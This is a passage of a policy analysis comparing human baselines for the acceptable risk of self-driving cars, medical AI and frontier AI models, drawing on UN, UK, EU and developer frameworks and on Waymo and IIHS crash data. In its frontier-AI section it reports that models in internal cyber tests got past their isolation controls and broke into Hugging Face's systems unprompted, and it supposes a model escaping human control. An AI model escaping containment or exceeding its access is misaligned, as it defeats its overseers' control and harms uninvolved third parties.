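|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | The safety of the existing system | Loosens the limit |
| MEM | The lowest death rate of any age group | None, although higher child mortality can loosen it |
| ALARP | The cost of making the system safer | None, although a lower money value on safety can loosen it |

Germany's positive risk balance applies GAMAB, the rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one, with human drivers as the existing system. It comes from a government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that officials should approve automated driving only if it causes fewer collisions than people do. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) found that this criterion was attracting more attention than the older rules. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous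 Vehicles?* objects that a net figure is too abstract to reassure people, because it can hide places or situations where the cars are unusually dangerous.

### The competent and careful driver in UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems. They differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and it is only a template for national rules.

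Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the legal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months, until the end of January 2027, to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will then count as adopted and enter into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or said they will not apply it yet.

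The template imposes even less. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency NHTSA, each party should start its national process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

Under both texts, a manufacturer argues that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It makes this argument in a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that the authorities review. The drafts relied more on safety cases and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Officials in two countries could therefore apply the same wording to the same car and reach different conclusions.

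A revised version of the UK proposal on "national specificities" would also let manufacturers choose their method. They could start from data on real drivers (a driver-based approach) or from what a good driver does (a behaviour-based approach), or combine the two. The guidance would not presume that either approach was better. Manufacturers that use data on a driver population would have to select and interpret it appropriately.

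This guidance is still a draft too. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan for the forum to consider it in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027.

### Does the UN standard become local?

It can with driver-based methods. The table starts from the American and British death rates that Koopman and Widen report. It assumes that competent drivers are a third safer than average in both countries, although Goodall estimated a third for American crashes of all kinds, not for deaths.

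| Deaths per 100 million miles | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1.35 | 0.52 |
| Competent driver | 0.90 | 0.35 |

A car that causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles is safer than a competent driver in the United States. In the United Kingdom, it is slightly safer than the average driver but less safe than a competent one. Removing bad drivers from both baselines makes both limits stricter, but on this assumption the American limit is still 2.6 times the British one.

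The gap might be smaller than it looks. If Americans die on the road more often mainly because more of them drive drunk or too fast, competent drivers in the two countries may be nearly equally safe, and the standard would be close to uniform. If the cause is longer rural journeys or heavier cars, excluding bad drivers from the comparison would not narrow the gap much, and the comparison would have to use similar roads and vehicles.

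Behaviour-based methods depend less on local crash records. For example, regulators in every country can require a car to slow down near a school crossing, however often local drivers fail to. But countries still differ in their traffic laws and in what they consider good driving. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Britain has built its own set of behaviours from the framework its examiners use.

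Mutual recognition, however, could turn local variation in the evidence into a common standard set by the most lenient authority. If a manufacturer wins approval in one country on the basis of lenient driver data, other countries in the 1958 agreement may have to recognise that approval. Governments can prevent this either by agreeing on how to select the driver data or, as Britain is doing, by keeping a separate national decision on whether the car may drive itself on their roads.

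### Britain's two aims

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles, and the Department for Transport published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under the Act, the statement's aims are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain should be safer than they would be without them.

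Together the aims resemble a floor-plus-local rule, except that British drivers set the floor instead of a worldwide figure. The second aim is hard to judge because "than they would otherwise be" refers to British roads without the vehicles, not to British roads when the Act passed. The government wants to cut deaths and serious injuries on the roads by 65 per cent by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If it succeeded and traffic stayed the same, a vehicle that only matched today's average would be almost three times as dangerous as the average driver in 2035. Robotaxis could also miss the second aim by attracting people who would have taken a bus, which is safer than a car.

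The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three possible standards in their review of the law:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

A standard based on the average driver depends most on the local driving record, because a country with more drunk drivers gets a weaker standard. Local statistics barely matter to a standard based on a driver who never causes a crash, because the benchmark is zero at-fault crashes everywhere. Someone must still decide who was at fault, however. Everyone the commissions consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The commissions left the choice to the transport secretary.

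The draft sets the standard at careful and competent driving and treats it as a minimum. The Department for Transport rejects a higher standard, partly because nobody has defined one. It also argues that going beyond the UN regulation would delay vehicles that might save lives. To show that delay matters, it cites Waymo's US record, which suggests that some systems already outperform the average driver.

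Some respondents to an earlier Department for Transport call for evidence objected to this comparator. The department received 80 responses, including 65 from organisations, none of which was a university or a disability group. A common criticism was that comparison with human drivers, especially average ones, could entrench an unambitious standard. Several respondents pointed out that people expect more of trains and planes. Others proposed checking before launch only that the developer had followed good engineering practice, and comparing the vehicles with human drivers later, once there was enough data.

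### Why the draft contains no number

Two people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The department refused, mainly because there is too little evidence to test whether vehicles meet such a target. No company yet runs self-driving vehicles at scale in Great Britain, and small pilots cannot produce statistically significant results.

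The problem is severe for deaths. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it would take about 576 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle kills no more often than the average British driver. That distance is ten times the driverless mileage in the Waymo study that the department cites. A comparison with competent drivers would take about 864 million miles.

Testing against a target for all crashes would take far less driving, since crashes are much more common than deaths. But the department warns that its statistics may not capture every kind of collision, and that some police forces have had trouble recording them. This hardly affects the national trend, but it makes local comparisons unreliable. Risk also varies between types of road, and there may be too little data for any one area. Crash figures also arrive too late to help with the first decision.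 Junietz, Steininger and Winner also doubt that anyone can prove safety before launch. They would rely on observing every incident and updating the software when a problem appears.

These are good reasons not to require a number before the first vehicles go on the road, but weaker reasons never to set one. The Act also requires the transport secretary to report every year on whether the vehicles are meeting its aims, and a report on the second aim needs an estimate of how dangerous the roads would have been without the vehicles. Without an agreed baseline, a minister could choose the most flattering comparison each year.

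The draft relies on behaviour instead. Vehicles should obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably, among other things. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the whole fleet will be as safe as they are and roads will become safer. This is plausible but unproven. An examiner can see that a car handles a roundabout well, but not whether it will fail to recognise one unusual vehicle in a million. In a driving test for people, the examiner can take human eyesight and common sense for granted.

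### Principle 10 and comparable places

Principle 10 of the draft is the clearest use of a local baseline in any of these texts. It covers the "specificities of the territory" where the vehicle will operate. If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and circumstances and be sufficiently representative of unimpaired, undistracted drivers in Great Britain who follow the traffic rules.

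A developer therefore could not win authorisation just by showing that its cars are safer than human drivers in Phoenix. Even a comparison with British drivers would have to be based on roads like those where the vehicle will run.

The principle makes the baseline local without letting bad local driving lower the standard. This answers part of the objection to unjust baselines, since more drunk driving would not permit more dangerous robotaxis. But poor roads or slow ambulances can make even careful driving deadly, so a country that copied the principle would still have a more lenient limit if its government had neglected the roads.

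Principle 10 may also be expensive to satisfy. A developer that compares its vehicles with human drivers would need a separate set of British data, even though the department favours international rules partly because they make it cheaper to enter a market. The developer could avoid most of the data cost by relying on behavioural tests, since the requirement applies only to comparisons with human drivers. Principle 6 also limits reliance on averages, because vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

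The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the principles were still a draft in early December. ITS UK, an industry body, called the draft a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). A driverless service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, so cities may add their own conditions and could in effect refuse a vehicle that met the national standard. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses what London should consider before it consents, including road danger, congestion and access for disabled people.

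### The EU, the United States, China and India

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. As published, they offered manufacturers an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for cars, buses, coaches and lorries across the EU. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, a lower rate than the British average. The limit is the same in every member state, although some have much more dangerous roads than others. But a manufacturer could use a different measure if it showed that the risk was reasonable compared with that of comparable transport in the area where the vehicle would run. For vehicles that drive themselves only part of the time, the rules on EUR-Lex rely on a UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

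The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, so federal law does not specify what to compare them with. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) lists safety cases and driverless deployment among the proposed topics and gives July 2027 as the end of the comment period.

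If American regulators did choose a human baseline, they would have to decide how local to make it. Koopman reports 0.51 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts, 1.73 in South Carolina and 1.11 nationally. Automated cars with a rate of 0.9 would be safer than existing traffic in South Carolina and in the country as a whole, but much more dangerous than existing traffic in Massachusetts.

The choice of baseline matters mainly when a system is only a little better than people. In the discussion after his talk, Koopman suggested that automated cars should be 100 times better than human drivers. He included a factor of ten for uncertainty about how they perform and another ten because they may shift risk from some people to others. A car 100 times as safe as the American average would cause about 0.011 deaths per 100 million miles, far below the rate in any state.

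China and India have not committed to the UN comparator. Inside Global Tech reported in May that China planned a public consultation and might adopt the global template, and that India could use it to shape its own rules. In India, where traffic is more mixed and many people ride motorcycles, American or European data on careful drivers would be a poor substitute for local evidence.

### Medical AI: foreign approvals and acceptable residual risk

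Many health regulators have too few staff to assess every new device, so they rely on foreign approvals. In the simplest version, a company shows that a trusted foreign agency has approved its product, and the local regulator checks that the product is the same and issues a licence. This saves time and can prevent a small agency from approving something it does not understand. But the local regulator also adopts the foreign agency's choice of what to compare the device with, often without discussing it.

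US regulators often compare a machine with another machine. The Food and Drug Administration clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the US market, which is a form of GAMAB. A ministry that relies on this clearance learns that the new product is about as safe and effective as an older one on the US market, but not whether it is better than the clinicians in the ministry's own hospitals, or than nothing.

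Reliance can therefore keep out useful systems and let in unsuitable ones. If Region H licenses only what Region L has approved, it cannot license the system that causes 8 harms per million cases, which Region L rejects because its own clinicians cause only 5. Yet it would license a system that causes 4 harms per million in Region L, even if Region H's older scanners made that system far more dangerous. A procedure like EU-M4all would let the ministry use a foreign assessment without adopting the foreign comparator.

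The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to identify the risks and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. They must then judge the remaining (residual) risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act gives no number and names no human comparator, so its wording does not settle disputes over what is acceptable. For example, a supplier could argue that 8 harms per million is acceptable where clinicians cause 20, and a critic could answer that it is unacceptable because a better system exists.

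EU law on medical devices requires a manufacturer to weigh the risks against the benefit to patients and take account of the state of the art. This favours comparing a device with the best current practice rather than with an understaffed local clinic. The AI Act requires the data used to train and test a system to reflect the geographical setting in which people will use it, where the system's purpose requires this. As with Principle 10, the evidence has to fit the place, but a poor local record does not by itself justify a higher risk.

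No supplier has to pass the test yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, which included medical devices under the original Act. Until then, companies and the bodies that check their devices have time to agree on what "acceptable" means. Their answer will need to work across the EU, because a manufacturer whose device passes can sell it to a rural clinic in Romania as well as to a university hospital in Munich.

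## Developers' policies: baselines for risks that cross borders

A faulty diagnostic device harms the patients of the clinics that use it, so a regulator can compare its errors with those of the clinicians it replaces. A general-purpose AI model can harm people far from its users. If it helps someone in one country shut down a hospital network in another, the patients there bear the risk, although they may have gained nothing from the model and their government never approved it. A high rate of cybercrime in the attacker's country does not justify exposing people elsewhere to more of it.

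Such harm can happen even without a deployment for a local regulator to approve or refuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests of how well the company's models could attack computer systems. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

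### What developers compare their models with

Many developers of the most capable ("frontier") models judge these dangers by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. None of them depends on place, but it matters whether they move over time. A baseline set at the world of 2023 stays fixed, while one based on existing models rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

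*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) defines a pre-AI baseline as one that leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. It recommends that developers state their choice and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

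The wording of the policies that Williams and colleagues quote affects what a model is compared with. In 2025 Microsoft's framework compared a model with the tools available at the time, including models that anyone could download, so its baseline changed as those tools did. Meta's most serious threshold applied only if a threat would not occur without "this particular model", so if two equally dangerous models were available, both might fall below it. Amazon asked what a model added to "publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include other AI models.

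### Ten small steps

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack without modern AI is 1 per cent a year. Companies then release ten models, each of which raises that chance by 0.3 percentage points. Each company compares its model with those already available and accepts an increase of up to 0.5 points.

| Release | Chance of an attack per year | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the world without modern AI |
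|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.3% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 4th | 2.2% | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 7th | 3.1% | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 10th | 4.0% | 0.3 points | 3.0 points |

All ten models pass, but together they quadruple the chance of an attack. The later releases look safer in proportional terms, because the first raises the risk by 30 per cent and the tenth by only 8 per cent, from 3.7 to 4.0. Region L kept resetting its own baseline in the earlier example, but its regulator could at least have looked back through its records. Here ten companies decide separately, and each can truthfully report a small increase.

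Measuring against a pre-AI baseline would show the growth. If the companies agreed to add no more than 1 point in total, the fourth model would put them over that limit. Its developer could complain that the model was no more dangerous than the three before it. Without a way to divide the allowance, a fixed baseline favors the companies that release first.

### Lowering safeguards after a competitor's release

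By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. One of the most detailed clauses, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, let the company relax its safeguards if another developer produced a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

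Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can make these judgements reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still working out whether its own model had crossed a danger threshold. Judging a competitor's model is harder, especially if the competitor keeps some of its safeguards secret.

Even if a developer is right about its competitor, relaxing its own safeguards could still cause harm. An attacker might not know about the more dangerous model, might find it difficult to switch to, or might do more damage with both models than with either alone. Accidental harm could also increase, since bad health advice does more damage as more people receive it. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, adding a second like it roughly doubles the risk.

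Williams and colleagues also warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Transport rules such as GAMAB compare new systems with existing ones, but the company being compared can't lower the standard itself.

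Their asbestos example shows how the reasoning can fail. A worker has jobs at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can say that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines was enough to cause the cancer. Each owner's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though together they caused the worker's death. Some courts would hold all five liable.

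### How the policies have changed

Anthropic has removed its clause on lowering safeguards, but it has also withdrawn a broader promise, made in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise that the company will follow those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) still listed Version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

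Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

The new policy sets conditions for arguing from marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

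GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic publishes these assessments in regular Risk Reports, which cover both overall and marginal risk. This makes it harder for overall risk to grow unnoticed, but does not stop it from growing. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses an almost pre-AI baseline, a world with only the best models of 2023.

Competitors' progress and precautions can also raise the standard Anthropic must meet. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it must delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with similarly capable models can make such a case, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions, but this second commitment doesn't apply if even one of them cannot.

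The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, set out proposed principles for AI legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month.

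The competitor clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

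### Absolute limits and the case for marginal risk

The main alternative is to limit the risk itself, whatever competitors do. In 2024 Leonie Koessler and colleagues recommended that developers decide how much risk is too much and use that limit to set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. They thought developers should base most decisions on capabilities for now, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable.

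Ziosi and colleagues cite their work alongside the uniform limits used in American aviation and British nuclear power. In American aviation, the regulator rather than the companies sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Capability thresholds are a poor substitute for such limits because they often leave out who might misuse a model and how well defended the targets are. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin, which many developers do not include.

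In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West go further, arguing that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify weaker thresholds, replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones. Their main concern is military AI, which they want to meet the same thresholds as other safety-critical systems. Anthropic's withdrawal of its unilateral promise fits their prediction of a race to the bottom, since the company gave competition as the reason, but its later pause fits less well.

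A fixed limit for each product would not stop the total from growing either. Ten nuclear plants at the British limit create about ten times the risk of one, and each of the ten AI models in the example would meet a fixed limit of 0.5 points if it were the only model. To cap the total, someone has to divide an overall allowance among the models, as MEM does for technical systems, and no developer can do that alone.

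Total risk is also hard to measure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges how hard it is to make safety arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. A developer that cannot estimate the total risk cannot show that it has met an absolute limit. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure. Williams and colleagues consider the marginal approach sensible in general but object to using competitors as the baseline.

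Marginal risk also shows what a particular decision would change. Suppose an eleventh model is no more useful to attackers than the ten they already have, so the yearly chance stays at 4 per cent. An absolute limit of 2 per cent would block the model without preventing any attacks, and clinics that could have used it would lose the benefit. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework similarly says that some safeguards have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them. These are good reasons to consider marginal risk when deciding on one release, but governments still need an estimate of total risk to know when to intervene.

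### When a worse situation calls for a stricter limit

Developers also have to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law on frontier AI sets it much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies' financial threshold is far too high for most African countries.

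In one comparison, a $200 billion loss would equal about 6 per cent of the United Kingdom's annual output and about 150 per cent of Kenya's. The UK could use its $175 billion of reserves and borrow the rest. Kenya has only $10 billion in reserves and might need an international bailout lasting decades.

Ireri and colleagues would therefore call an economic loss severe if it reached 5 per cent of a country's GDP. That is about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa. In the UK it would be $180 billion, close to the companies' own figure. In the United States it would be well over $1 trillion, a weaker standard than the companies' current one. Their main threshold for deaths and grave injuries is thousands of people, regardless of the country's wealth.

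The paper's other argument is that developers may miss harms that spread through weak infrastructure, because they mostly test their models for richer settings. When one system fails, others that depend on it may fail too. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 needed for universal health coverage.

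Ireri and colleagues draw a parallel with the global campaign to eradicate malaria that began in 1955. It used much the same strategy everywhere and failed in Africa, where weak health systems were struggling to treat existing cases. The parallel makes untested dangers plausible but does not show how likely they are. But AI is already arriving. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

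Ireri and colleagues conclude that developers should test for African conditions, with African researchers involved. Their argument also implies that the same limit on expected deaths requires a stricter limit on the chance of an attack where hospitals are weaker. Suppose a successful attack on the power grid would kill 10 people in Region L, where hospitals have generators, and 100 in Region H, where most hospitals do not. If each region accepts at most one expected death a year from AI-assisted attacks, a model may raise the yearly chance of a successful attack by up to 10 percentage points in Region L but only 1 point in Region H.

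A relative threshold has the opposite effect for diagnosis. Region H's poor medical record is a reason to allow a diagnostic system there, because the system would replace some of the errors behind that record. A model that helps attackers doesn't replace any existing harm, and weak hospitals make its effects worse. Before relaxing a limit, a regulator therefore needs to know whether the system would reduce the local problem or whether the problem would make the system more dangerous. Both can be true of a general-purpose model that both doctors and attackers use.

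Region H could not enforce the stricter limit alone, because the attackers may be anywhere. The developer would have to apply the 1-point limit worldwide, which could delay tools that Region H's own clinics need. The developer could reduce such delays by restricting only the dangerous uses. Anthropic, for example, uses automated filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and exempts some trusted users. But attackers may find ways around the filters.

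The other option is to make the targets harder to damage. OpenAI wants governments to give defenders advanced AI and deal with old weaknesses such as underfunded maintenance. If this gave Region H's hospitals working generators and cut the deaths from an attack to 10, the region could accept the same limit as Region L instead of the stricter one it needs now.

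## Crash records: self-driving cars measured against local drivers

For most uses of AI, regulators have only rough estimates of how often people make harmful mistakes. Driving is an exception, because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. The American robotaxi company Waymo also publishes how far its cars have travelled without a human driver. A regulator could use these figures to set a local crash limit for automated cars, but would first have to decide which version of the local crash record to trust.

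### Road deaths around the world

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025 (WHO, *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed*, 2026). Since 2011, deaths have fallen by 9 per cent and deaths per head by 21 per cent (iRAP, *WHO new data*). Between 2010 and 2021, however, deaths fell by 36 per cent in WHO's European Region but rose by 17 per cent in its African Region. In 2021 the European Region had 6.7 deaths per 100,000 people (WHO, *European status report on road safety 2025*, 2025) and the African Region had 19.4 (WHO, 2023).

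The gap is wider if we count deaths per vehicle. Africa has 19 per cent of the world's road deaths but only 3 per cent of its vehicles. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have about 60 per cent of the vehicles. That works out at nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as in rich countries.

A limit for automated cars has to be based on deaths per distance driven. The *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025) from ITF, a transport policy body linked to the OECD, describes this as the best measure in theory. The figures below are for 2024, except the Danish and American distance figures, which are for 2023.

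| Country | Deaths per 100,000 people | Deaths per billion vehicle-km |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Sweden | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Denmark | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| United States | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| Colombia | 15.4 | no figure |

The American road death rate is seven times Norway's per person but four times per kilometre, because Americans drive more. Self-driving cars that caused 4 deaths per billion kilometres would cause about half as many deaths per kilometre as American traffic and twice as many as Norwegian traffic.

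Only 22 countries in the ITF report have figures for distance driven, and all of them are rich. The countries where a relative threshold would be most lenient therefore often lack the data to set one. Their death counts are uncertain too. In the official statistics compiled in World Road Statistics' *The uneven road to zero*, North America has the highest rate of any region, at 11.43 deaths per 100,000 people. Africa's official rate must therefore be lower, yet WHO estimates its rate at 19.4. Because the official count misses deaths, an African regulator who used it would set a much stricter limit for robotaxis than the real danger on the roads justifies.

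### Building a human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in more detail than national death rates allow. To build its benchmark, Waymo starts with police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate. It counts only the passenger vehicles that crashed on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways, and divides that count by the miles people drove on those roads.

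The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so in 2022 there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash involving one of its cars. Comparing that count with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the company's cars look about 75 per cent more dangerous than they are.

Waymo then adjusts for location within each city. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and robotaxis spend more time in them because more people want rides there. The benchmark therefore weights each district by its share of Waymo's driving.

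The last step corrects for crashes that nobody reported to the police. American officials estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo's benchmark for injuries is about 1.47 times the police count (1 ÷ 0.68). The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary from place to place. If drivers in one city reported 85 per cent of their injury crashes, the benchmark there would be about 25 per cent too high. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

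Some differences remain in the comparison. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot match the comparison by time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages. None of its current cities gets much snow.

### Waymo's record by city

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

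| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo cars | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 per cent, or about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58.

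The human crash rates vary much more across cities than Waymo's do. San Francisco's benchmark is 3.4 times Phoenix's, while the highest Waymo rate is only 1.7 times the lowest. Most of the variation in the last column therefore comes from the human benchmarks. Atlanta has Waymo's second-highest injury-crash rate but also its second-largest reduction, because the human benchmark there is so high.

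Waymo's cars beat the local benchmark in all five cities, so a relative threshold with *k* = 1 would admit them to each. For a less safe car, the result could depend on the city. Suppose a car has 2.2 injury crashes per million miles. Its crash rate would be 13 per cent higher than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 67 per cent lower than that of drivers in San Francisco. Replacing a million miles of human driving with this car would add 0.25 injury crashes in Phoenix and prevent 4.5 in San Francisco. The car would be allowed in San Francisco even if the rule required cars to be twice as safe as local drivers, because the threshold there would be about 3.4. A uniform threshold of 2 would keep it out of both cities.

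### Why another study ranks the cities differently

The case for admitting this car only to San Francisco depends on Waymo's benchmarks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has built different benchmarks. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crashes that companies reported to the road safety agency NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Throughout that period, companies had to report even trivial incidents. In one, a car scraped its underside as it turned into a parking lot.

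The three researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents and removed those that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. That left 736 with usable descriptions. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's name on the car. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

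Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. That is 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The table gives the rates by city, with Waymo's own figures for injury crashes in the last column.

| City | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference | Waymo's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −71% |
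| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −84% |

The Austin result means very little because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, the cars would have been 48 per cent safer than local drivers. (The study gives the Austin increase as 3 per cent, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives it as 4 per cent.)

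San Francisco is more puzzling. Waymo's own figures show a larger reduction in injury crashes there than in the other three cities, but the IIHS study found a much smaller reduction there than in Phoenix. In both sources, Waymo's cars crash somewhat more often per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The results differ because the sources use different crash rates for human drivers.

Part of the explanation is that the IIHS rates in the table cover all police-reported crashes, including those without injuries. Drivers must report damage above $300 in Arizona and above $1,000 in California, so Phoenix's police records contain more minor crashes. When Teoh and colleagues count only injury crashes, human drivers in the two cities have almost the same rate, at 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.27 in San Francisco.

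That still leaves Waymo's much higher benchmark of 6.71 for San Francisco. Taking out the correction for unreported crashes helps to locate the difference.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Phoenix | Los Angeles | Austin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 1.95 | 2.49 | 3.25 | 6.71 |
| Waymo's benchmark without the correction | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.21 | 4.56 |
| IIHS | 1.33 | 1.73 | 1.42 | 1.27 |

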